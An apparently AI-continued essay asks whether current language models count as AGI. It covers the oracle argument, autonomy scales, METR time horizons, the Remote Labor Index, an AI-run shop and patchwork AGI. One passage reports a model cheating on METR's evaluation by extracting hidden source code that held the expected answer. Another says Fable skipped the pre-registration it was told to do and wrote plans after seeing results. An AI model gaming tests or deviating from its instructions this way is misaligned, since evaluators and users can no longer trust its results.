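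An exam result can mean different things for a person and a machine. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept this in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, even though they claimed as early as 2023 that AGI had arrived. Someone who passes a law exam probably has many related skills that the exam didn't cover, whereas a model's developers may have trained it narrowly on that type of question. An expert-level score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, unless the model's developers could not have prepared it for that kind of question.

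### An oracle that answers only when asked

Chen and colleagues admit that LLMs do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them. They argue that general intelligence does not require this autonomy, and compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

The comparison is persuasive up to a point. Suppose a finance director consulted such an oracle about her company's annual accounts. She could ask what to do first, do it, report the result and ask what to do next. The accounts would be excellent, and she would have done little except follow instructions. It would be odd to say the oracle lacked intelligence just because she had to keep asking.

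But the example depends largely on the oracle's accuracy. If a receipt is missing because somebody left it in a car, the oracle knows. An LLM would have to notice that the receipt was missing, think of places where it might be and get someone to look. In an open environment, answering accurately often requires investigating first. An example that assumes accurate answers can't show that a generally intelligent system could do without the ability to investigate.

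Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought the argument moved too quickly from "intelligence" to "general intelligence". People might well call an oracle intelligent, but general intelligence could require more, such as forming new goals in novel situations and pursuing them adaptively. Chen and colleagues say that autonomy matters for moral responsibility and is not what intelligence consists of. Conner points out that autonomy could still be a requirement, as oxygen is for fire.

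Conner also questioned Chen and colleagues' use of Stephen Hawking to show that a person who communicates almost entirely through text and synthesised speech can be highly intelligent. The example is a good argument against requiring physical movement, but it doesn't show that autonomy is unnecessary, because Hawking was as autonomous as anyone else.

One possible reply to Conner is that forming goals can be an ability or a habit. An LLM asked which of a company's problems most deserves attention can pick one and defend its choice, so it has at least some of the ability. It lacks the habit of raising the matter when nobody has asked. A retired accountant who never thinks about accounts until a friend needs help has not become less intelligent.

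The line between an oracle and an agent is also blurry. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) distinguishes control over one's own work from access to an environment. An oracle that had this control but no access to an environment could still break a question into parts, ask itself further questions, revise its plan and decide when to stop. LLMs that reason at length before replying already do something like this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that high ability and agency can in theory be separated, but adds that a question-answering machine in a persistent world is an agent anyway. It acts by producing text, as the finance director's oracle does each time it tells her what to do next.

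The oracle gives good support to the view that intelligence does not require acting unprompted, but much less to the view that a system can be generally intelligent without being able to complete a long task.

### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including novel ones, and autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. But Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", quote Gubrud's 1997 definition. It describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and that people can use in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. This is rather close to the economic definitions that Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard as later inventions.

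Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter, whose measure supports them on breadth and on the pursuit of goals. But the measure conflicts with another of their arguments, that similar behaviour can come from very different processes and so tells us little about intelligence. They give the example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they hadn't seen before, without necessarily having any abstract idea of a person. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and don't consider how an agent works inside. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can reasonably hold both views, but Legg and Hutter's measure supports only the first.

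Marcus's own standards have not always included autonomy either. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which he helped write, includes planning under one of its ten abilities, but none of the ten is choosing goals or working without supervision.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more convincing about benchmarks. A benchmark isolates particular skills under controlled conditions, and companies have a financial incentive to train for it. Their paper cites medical tests on which models answered accurately even when key information was missing, but performed inconsistently after minor changes to the questions. This suggests that the models were not reaching their answers the way the test designers intended.

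They also describe a comparison in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. The final verdicts often agreed, but when evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lose confidence or withhold judgement, while the LLMs tended to give confident answers. An accounting agent with the same habit might guess what unexplained payments were for, and be right about most of them, when a careful bookkeeper would ask.

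This shows that high scores are not enough to establish general intelligence. To show that LLMs lack it, Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on several factual claims they made about current systems in early 2026. Some of these claims are less accurate now.

Their claim about mathematics has held up least well. LLMs had by then solved some of the open problems associated with Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that this mainly reflected a rapid search through existing techniques, and that some of the problems had remained open because they were obscure. Later that year, AI played a central part in solving the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, neither of which was obscure. The proofs may still have combined existing techniques in new ways, as many proofs by human mathematicians do. Solving problems this difficult also weakens the claim that LLMs struggle with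 long chains of reasoning, at least in mathematics.

Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 also seems to weaken the claim that LLMs are brittle in unfamiliar situations. But the games in that test share a format, so the result is only modest evidence of how LLMs would perform in a business or a household, where even the form of the next problem is unpredictable.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also said that LLMs depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate the results and correct errors. Astra's verification of the Navier–Stokes proof shows that AI can do much of the evaluation, at least in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof line by line. No such software can detect when an accounting agent has misunderstood a supplier's email. The point about formulating tasks still holds, since people had identified both problems as important long before any AI worked on them.

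These results have little bearing on their claim that LLMs lack persistent goals. A harness can store a goal and supply it to the model each day, but whether the system then has a persistent goal depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. These figures are evidence that cheap, generally intelligent systems are not yet in use everywhere. They are less relevant to whether such a system exists, because a system could have general intelligence and still have little economic effect due to its price, the law or the slowness of firms to adopt it. Morris and colleagues leave deployment out of their definition for much the same reason.

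### Choosing goals, pursuing them and recovering from mistakes

Choosing a goal, carrying it out and correcting mistakes are separate parts of autonomy, and the argument doesn't depend equally on all of them.

Hardly anyone in the dispute requires a system to choose its own ultimate goals. Legg and Hutter's agent receives its goal from outside. AI companies seem to accept the same arrangement, based on the definitions Lassiter and Bent (2026) collected in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI, for example, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Even an agent that must have persistent goals only has to keep a goal over time, no matter who chose it. Lassiter and Bent list this kind of consistency separately from autonomy.

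Conner's suggestion about forming new goals is more demanding, but how demanding depends on which goals Conner means. When an accounting agent finds two payments without invoices and sets out to explain them, it has formed a new goal in response to a novel situation, although only as a step towards the goal it was given. Current agents already meet the requirement if such goals are enough, but they probably don't if a system must also decide what is ultimately worth doing.

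It would be hard to test whether an agent can set its own goals, because an agent that could choose any goal might choose one it had already achieved. Legg and Hutter noticed a similar problem with rewards. An agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. An examiner would need an independent standard of which goals are worth having, and neither side has offered one.

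The ability to carry out a given goal matters much more to the argument. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination, and the car has to work out the rest, including decisions it must make too quickly to consult anyone. Quattrociocchi and colleagues require a generally intelligent system to have this ability, as do Legg and Hutter.

Chen and colleagues say that intelligence does not require autonomy, but their own definition may require some. Preparing a year's accounts is a cognitive task that people can do. If a system succeeds only when a person divides the work into suitable questions, the ability belongs to the person and the system together. The definition allows exceptions, since it covers only "almost all" human cognitive tasks, but jobs that take days or weeks are too common to be exceptions.

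Recovering from mistakes is also important in long jobs. Suppose that preparing the accounts takes 100 steps, that an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and that any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, its chance of producing correct accounts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it corrects nine mistakes out of ten, the chance rises to about 90%. An agent could therefore be very good at answering single questions but unreliable at the whole job, for reasons that might have little to do with how much it knows.

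Quattrociocchi and colleagues include error correction among the core components of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues are more tolerant of errors, pointing out that people have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert them confidently. This is a fair answer to the view that a generally intelligent system must never make things up. But one commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers are likely to be wrong, and so knows what to check, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. Chen and colleagues' argument requires LLMs to be capable of long tasks, so it probably also requires them to have some ability to predict their own errors.

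### Autonomy in "Levels of AGI"

Legg also co-wrote "Levels of AGI" with Morris and others. Unlike the 2007 measure, "Levels of AGI" grades a system's performance and generality without considering how independently it works. An "emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. The thresholds for "expert" and "exceptional" are the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals in the emerging category.

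Autonomy has a separate scale, which describes how people and the AI divide the work. For each level, Morris and colleagues suggest how capable a general system would probably have to be for the arrangement to work:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | General ability that would probably make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | None |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | None (a competent specialised system is enough) |
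| 2. Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does parts of the work | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Chen and colleagues' oracle fits into this scheme as a consultant, because it does nothing until somebody asks. If its answers were better than any human's across a wide enough range of tasks, it would also be superhuman. But OpenAI's charter makes autonomy a condition of AGI, so a pure oracle could not qualify, however good its answers were. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises "Levels of AGI" for making the role of autonomy explicit.

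Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still have to decide how much to allow. Morris and colleagues point out that somebody could build an AGI and choose not to let it work autonomously. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly accepts that LLMs show some general intelligence, and treats building agents that act on their own as a further step with dangers of its own. People who want AI to remain a consultant would find it hard to state their position if AGI were autonomous by definition.

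The two scales are partly linked, however. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help among the abilities general intelligence requires, and both help a system work alone. They also acknowledge that a system's performance can depend on the person using it. For example, they thought the image generator DALL-E 2 was capable of expert work but might be only competent in practice because most people found it too hard to write good instructions.

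Long tasks also make it hard to grade ability separately from autonomy. An assessor can measure how well an oracle answers a single question without giving it any autonomy. But to measure how well an AI prepares a year's accounts, the assessor has to let it decide what to do next. If a bookkeeper makes those decisions every morning, the grade will partly reflect her ability.

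## How single agents perform in open environments

Several groups have given agents long jobs, such as taking on freelance projects, writing software and running a shop, and let them decide what to do next. The results have been very uneven, partly because some of these settings are much more open than others.

### What makes an environment open

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls an environment open when the agent has to interpret what it sees and what tools it has, and no complete model of the task covers which of these matter or what they will do. An environment can be unpredictable without being open. Backgammon, for example, is unpredictable because of the dice, but its rules cover everything that can happen.

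An environment is closed if someone could list, before the job starts, every fact that might matter, every available action and what each action does, and open otherwise.

By this definition, openness depends on the setting, so an environment can be closed even if it is new to the agent. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player has to discover the rules, but the program that runs the game contains all of them and detects exactly when the player has won. An office is open even to a bookkeeper who has worked there for twenty years and finds almost nothing new, because next week's problem might come from a burst pipe or a director's divorce.

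Environments vary in how open they are. Mistakes tend to have worse consequences in open settings, where, as Foster notes, actions use up real resources and can be hard to reverse. For example, a player of ARC-AGI-3 can undo a move, but an agent that orders too many candles for a shop has to pay for them.

### Three older proposals

Some of the best-known proposals for testing AGI require success in an open environment. Wozniak's coffee test does, because every stranger's kitchen is different. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested in 2023 that an AI should turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months by selling things online. He would let people approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts.

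None of the recent evidence amounts to a full run of any of these tests, but some of it comes fairly close.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index resembles a small version of Nilsson's test. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created it because it was unclear how progress on benchmarks translates into economic value. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or more than 25 hours each on average. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each.

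An agent does the whole project and hands in the result. Human evaluators then compare it with what a paid professional produced. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By summer 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the rise may be due to the stronger harnesses that the Center for AI Safety used for the summer results.

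A score of 41.3% is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is only good at exams, because it means the AI's work was as good as a professional's on about two in five of these projects. But few clients would keep a freelancer whose work fell short most of the time.

The projects are also only partly open. Their quality is a matter of judgement, as in most real work, but each project is self-contained, so the agent doesn't have to find a client or agree on a price. The agent did the work, but people chose the goal, supplied the materials and graded the result.

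Agents seem to do worse when the work is specific to one organisation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI, compares agents with professionals differently. It uses the "time horizon", a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is not how long the agent can keep working, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

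METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on most of its tasks. An agent then attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write like this:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- P is the agent's chance of success.
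- t is the time a person takes.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half.
- k describes how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer.

Time horizons are much shorter when 80% success is required instead of 50%. According to Wikipedia, METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, which makes k about 0.53. A company would probably want more than 80% reliability for work such as accounting. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about nine seconds, but this isn't a serious estimate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

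Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports a similar drop for Astra, from 12 hours at 50% success to 70 minutes at 80%. These figures probably belong to Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR put at 12 hours by April, after correcting a calculation error in March (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). An 80% horizon of 70 minutes would also put Astra far behind an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was about 4 hours according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

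Even METR's figures are rough for the best models. Its range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limit. The human times are also uncertain, because when METR (2026) updated the tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

The tasks are also more closed than most jobs. METR designed them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that they involve no interaction with other agents and that few penalize mistakes, as METR acknowledges. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

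Even when the checks are automatic, people write the tasks, choose the harness, repair broken equipment and look for cheating. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating may show considerable ability, but it does not show that an agent can do the task. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

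*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. One was to design a new AI evaluation for METR's researchers to score. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their design work is improving, however. METR rated that of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it.

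Naam thinks agents perform much worse in real work than in tests. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's tests would give task lengths 33 times greater for OpenAI and 41 times greater for Google.

Part of the gap comes from a difference in who is timed. METR's testers, like new hires, don't know the project, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take one of METR's testers 2 hours 40 minutes. That would explain much of the gap at OpenAI but still leave a factor of about three. The messiness of real work probably explains at least part of the remainder.

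### A shop run by an AI

A shop in San Francisco comes closer to Suleyman's test. The start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card, up to $100,000 to spend and instructions to make a profit. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Luna failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day, but got an employee to come in at the last minute.

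Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By late April the shop had lost $13,000, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

Later accounts of its finances disagree. Huxiu puts the loss at $62,000 after four months. But a reporter for SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), visited in September and found that Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, a drop of $40,000. The larger figure might include costs that Andon Labs paid separately, or somebody may have confused the money lost with the money left. The smaller figure seems more reliable because the reporter visited the shop, where monitors show sales to the dollar.

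Either figure is a poor result, but it is hard to say how poor. Andon Labs committed to $7,500 a month in rent, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, and many human shopkeepers lose money in their first months. A fair comparison would need a human manager running a similar shop on the same budget, and nobody has set that up.

Luna's mistakes are more informative than the losses. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked an employee to remove it. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) describes how Luna had to be reminded of the attendance policy it had written when another employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna then recommended dismissal. In *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Pandey (2026) reports that people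 reviewed the decision and carried it out, and adds that the episode shows how agents struggle to act without direct prompts.

Andon Labs also obtained the permits, employed the staff legally, guaranteed their wages and promised to step in when necessary. The staff do all the physical work. One clerk said he was almost running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager.

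Luna may not be a single agent. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon's businesses use a lead agent, which acts as chief executive, and sub-agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. Whether the shop tests one agent or a group depends on whether the sub-agents are tools that Luna uses or separate agents working with it.

### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of harder tasks before its release. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. By that definition, which leaves out physical work and most whole jobs, he judged that Fable was almost AGI.

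One job was to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. Mollick could find no public instructions. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time. The task was new but fairly closed, since almost everything relevant was in the code.

Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before the work went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20–40%. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. But when Fable asked to start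 sending requests to local governments, he told it to make only a demonstration, because he worried that the business would charge people for a poor product. The trial is therefore good evidence that Fable can plan a business, but it didn't test whether Fable can run one.

Fable also wrote a research paper on the fees for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Its instructions were to find a question, get the data, register the methods publicly in advance and write the paper. Fable did most of this, with less than an hour of Mollick's time. But it never registered the methods, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis and cut nothing. Mollick thought the paper was close to a real contribution, but neither he nor anyone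 else has fully checked it.

Mollick's trial in the humanities exposed a different weakness, as Fable did not detect flaws in its own work until he complained. It turned a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into a website. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was dreary and the second was childish. Fable corrected these problems within minutes of his complaints.

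In all these trials Mollick chose the goal and judged the result, and in the Auden project he also made the decisions about taste. His trials are less systematic than a benchmark, and he chose which ones to describe, but they show more clearly than a score can where a person still had to step in. Fable needed someone to say that the work was dull, too long or not ready for customers, but it rarely needed help with a technical step.

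### Controlling a humanoid robot

Language models lack the body that the coffee test requires, but they can control one. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had several models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

This is impressive for a general-purpose language model. But people supplied the tasks and the simulated body, and a simulation is a closed environment because a program determines everything that can happen in it. A stranger's kitchen might contain something no one planned for, such as a dog or a coffee machine with a broken switch. The result is therefore better evidence that a language model can control a body than that it could pass Wozniak's test.

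### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus and Brundage drew up their ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In shortened form, they are:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
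5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Translate any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

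In September, Marcus thought Astra met one or two of these. The case is probably strongest for the last, since Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is good evidence for the fourth, although those games are much smaller than most commercial ones. The ninth is more doubtful. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a result as important as many that win Nobel Prizes, but it worked with a mathematician.

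The tasks about films, novels, biographies and legal briefs are harder to score than they look. Current models can often do them, but the list requires them to do so reliably, and it doesn't specify how many invented facts or cases would count as failure. Whether work merits a prize is a matter of taste. Marcus's count could therefore be too low even if success on eight tasks is far from certain.

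Most of the ten tasks also have little to do with open environments. A model can read a novel or translate a proof without dealing with unexpected events outside the text. A good shopkeeper might manage only two or three of the tasks, and an agent that managed eight might still be unable to run a shop.

### Would people pass?

The main objection to these tests, as that shopkeeper illustrates, is that many people would fail them too. Hardly anyone could write a prize-winning novel. No freelancer could do professional work in all 23 fields of the Remote Labor Index, and a good architect might score far below 41% because she can't animate a video. The blog emptysqua.re points out that some of METR's human testers gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time, and METR's task lengths average only the successful attempts. Mollick would also have questioned any person who promised him a profitable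 business for 20 minutes of his time a month.

The objection works against anyone who treats a low score as proof that a system lacks general intelligence. If an architect who fails at animation can still be generally intelligent, so can an AI. The objection also suggests that Fable already has more breadth on the Remote Labor Index than any individual.

The usual reply is that people learn on the job. The architect could become a competent animator in a few years. A closer comparison is a new shop worker, who makes many mistakes in the first week and fewer in the tenth. An employee who had been told that the object on the floor was an electrical cover would stop asking people to pick it up. On this view, what matters is whether performance improves with experience, and Luna's record shows little sign of improvement.

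This is a good reply, but most of the evidence doesn't test it. METR's agents start afresh on every attempt, and the Remote Labor Index scores separate projects. Astra learned quickly within each game of ARC-AGI-3, but Huxiu notes that it discards the notation it invents and can't build on it from one task to the next. A better test, which a new bookkeeper could also take, would be to give an agent the same company's accounts every month for a year, tell it about its mistakes and see whether it repeated them.

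Newer models may be getting better at knowing when to ask for help, which people also have to learn. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user who was changing careers wanted a website for job applications. The previous model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site. The newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the user was moving into. A single demonstration by the company that sells the model proves little, but asking was clearly the better decision.

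Andon Labs expects its shop to improve in another way, by replacing the model behind Luna whenever a better one appears. The founders think this could eventually make the shop profitable. An ordinary shop whose owner hired a more capable manager every few months might also keep improving, even if none of the managers learned anything.

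## Criteria that judge a whole system

Some researchers think a network of AI agents could have general intelligence even if none of the agents has it. Similarly, if Andon Market improves because its founders keep replacing the model behind Luna, the shop will have improved even though no single model has.

### Two meanings of "AI can do every task"

The sentence "AI can do every task" could mean either of these:

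- For every task, some AI can do it.
- Some one AI can do every task.

Every project in the Remote Labor Index can be done by some freelancer, because one has already done it, but no freelancer could do all 240. If C(a, t) means that agent a can do task t, the first claim is ∀t ∃a C(a, t), and the second is the negation of ∃a ∀t C(a, t). The two formulas differ only in the order of their quantifiers, but they aren't equivalent. If one AI can do every task, then every task has an AI that can do it, but the converse doesn't hold. A chess program, a translation program and a driverless car could all be excellent without any one machine being able to do all three jobs.

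A *router* is software that reads each task and passes it to one of the agents. If every task has an agent that can do it, and the router always picks such an agent, the router and the agents together can do every task. Anyone who counts this combination as one AI has to accept that a single AI can do every task, although none of the agents has become more capable.

Suppose a finance department has ten tasks. One agent can do the four bookkeeping tasks, another the three tax tasks, and another the three report-writing tasks. With a perfect router, they complete all ten. Suppose instead that the router picks the right agent only 90% of the time, and the wrong agent always fails. The network still completes nine tasks on average, but if the router's mistakes are independent, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A router that picked at random would complete all ten about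 once in 59,000 attempts.

A network performs much better if its agents can recognise tasks that are beyond them. Suppose the wrong agent always hands the task back, and the router's second choice is also right 90% of the time. Each task then succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten rises to about 90%. Adding up the agents' abilities is therefore a poor way to estimate what the network can do.

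The router in this example could be a table with ten rows, because someone has listed the tasks. In an open environment nobody could write that table, so the router would have to identify the kind of problem itself. It probably wouldn't have to be the generally intelligent part of the system, since recognising a job is usually easier than doing it. A hospital receptionist can send a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist without knowing how to treat him. But she uses a lot of general knowledge to do it, and a network that routed problems badly would waste its specialists.

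Routing also fails when a task needs abilities that no single agent has together, such as tax advice based on a close reading of the company's books. In that case, even the claim that every task has an AI that can do it is false, and something has to divide the task and combine the results.

### Patchwork AGI

The *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out the hypothesis in detail. The paper uses "AGI" to mean a general-purpose system that can do any task people can routinely do.

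Tomašev and colleagues start from the unevenness of current AI, which can reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. If different agents have different gaps, one can handle tasks that another can't. They give the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent assigns one agent to search for market news and company filings, another to extract the revenue and income figures, and a third to write and run code that analyses the trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a summary.

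They conclude that the group has an ability that no member has. That is true of the agents they describe, but those agents differ mainly in their tools. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code could probably write the report, much as Fable 5.2 found its own data and wrote a research paper for Mollick.

Harnesses are a better reason to expect specialisation. A harness for one field contains knowledge of that field and a way of working suited to it, which can make the agent less useful elsewhere. In an extreme case, the Duke University harness helped with one ARC-AGI-3 game but not another.

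Once agents differ, one can send a task to whichever other agent has the most skill or the right tools. If no single agent can do the task, they can divide it, reframe it or work on it together. Delegation also gets round the limits of any one agent, such as how much text it can handle at once. A central orchestrator might manage this, but Tomašev and colleagues think a network could do without one, because agents could look each other up in directories and buy the skills they lack.

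All of this requires agents to communicate, so Tomašev and colleagues stress the importance of shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents find tools and exchange requests. They think the spread of these standards may do as much to produce general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

Tomašev and colleagues make an economic argument that the best models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. They expect this to produce something like a market economy, with agents serving many particular needs and people mostly organising and checking the work. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

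This explains why companies might use many specialised agents, but they could do so even after somebody had built a single general model. For general intelligence to appear in a network *first*, connecting agents with uneven abilities must also be easier than filling the gaps in one of them.

Progress since the paper came out has not settled which is easier. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks, and by April 2026 METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was several times that. But agents have become better at working together too. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*.

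AI agents may have some natural advantages over human colleagues. They can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and a coordinator can in principle deal with every agent directly, without layers of management. Tomašev and colleagues add that copies of one model are less likely to pursue conflicting goals. This is in some tension with the rest of the hypothesis, because copies of one model also share its gaps, although different tools and harnesses can make them differ somewhat. If the model can't tell that a supplier's email is sarcastic, a hundred copies of it probably can't either.

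The change could be slow or sudden. If it remains expensive to replace human work with agents, the network will stay sparse. If common standards make this almost free, Tomašev and colleagues think the network could grow complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. A better orchestrator could also cause a sudden change by making better use of existing agents. In the finance department, with the same three agents, improving the router's accuracy from 90% to 99% would raise the chance of completing all ten tasks from 35% to 90%.

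In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a model of the future called Comprehensive AI Services, which Tomašev and colleagues cite as a precedent for this idea. Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many coordinated AI services, each with a bounded task, than from a single agent. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could extend itself to jobs that nobody had planned for, which a fixed set of specialists can't do, however good its router. In August 2025, Bank Underground's *The gathering swarm* also suggested that AGI might emerge from interactions among narrowly specialised agents.

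Tomašev and colleagues mainly add a concern with safety. Most methods for making AI safe apply to one model controlled by one developer. A company that deliberately assembled an AGI from parts could add safeguards as it went along, but nobody would be positioned to do this if the network formed by itself.

The Google DeepMind researchers are describing a possibility, and they write that their proposals concern a future network, not the agents in use today. Their position seems not to have changed. According to a Russian news report of 1 December 2026, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, they accept that there is no convincing evidence yet of a network with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and that AGI could instead arrive as a single model.

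### How would anyone notice?

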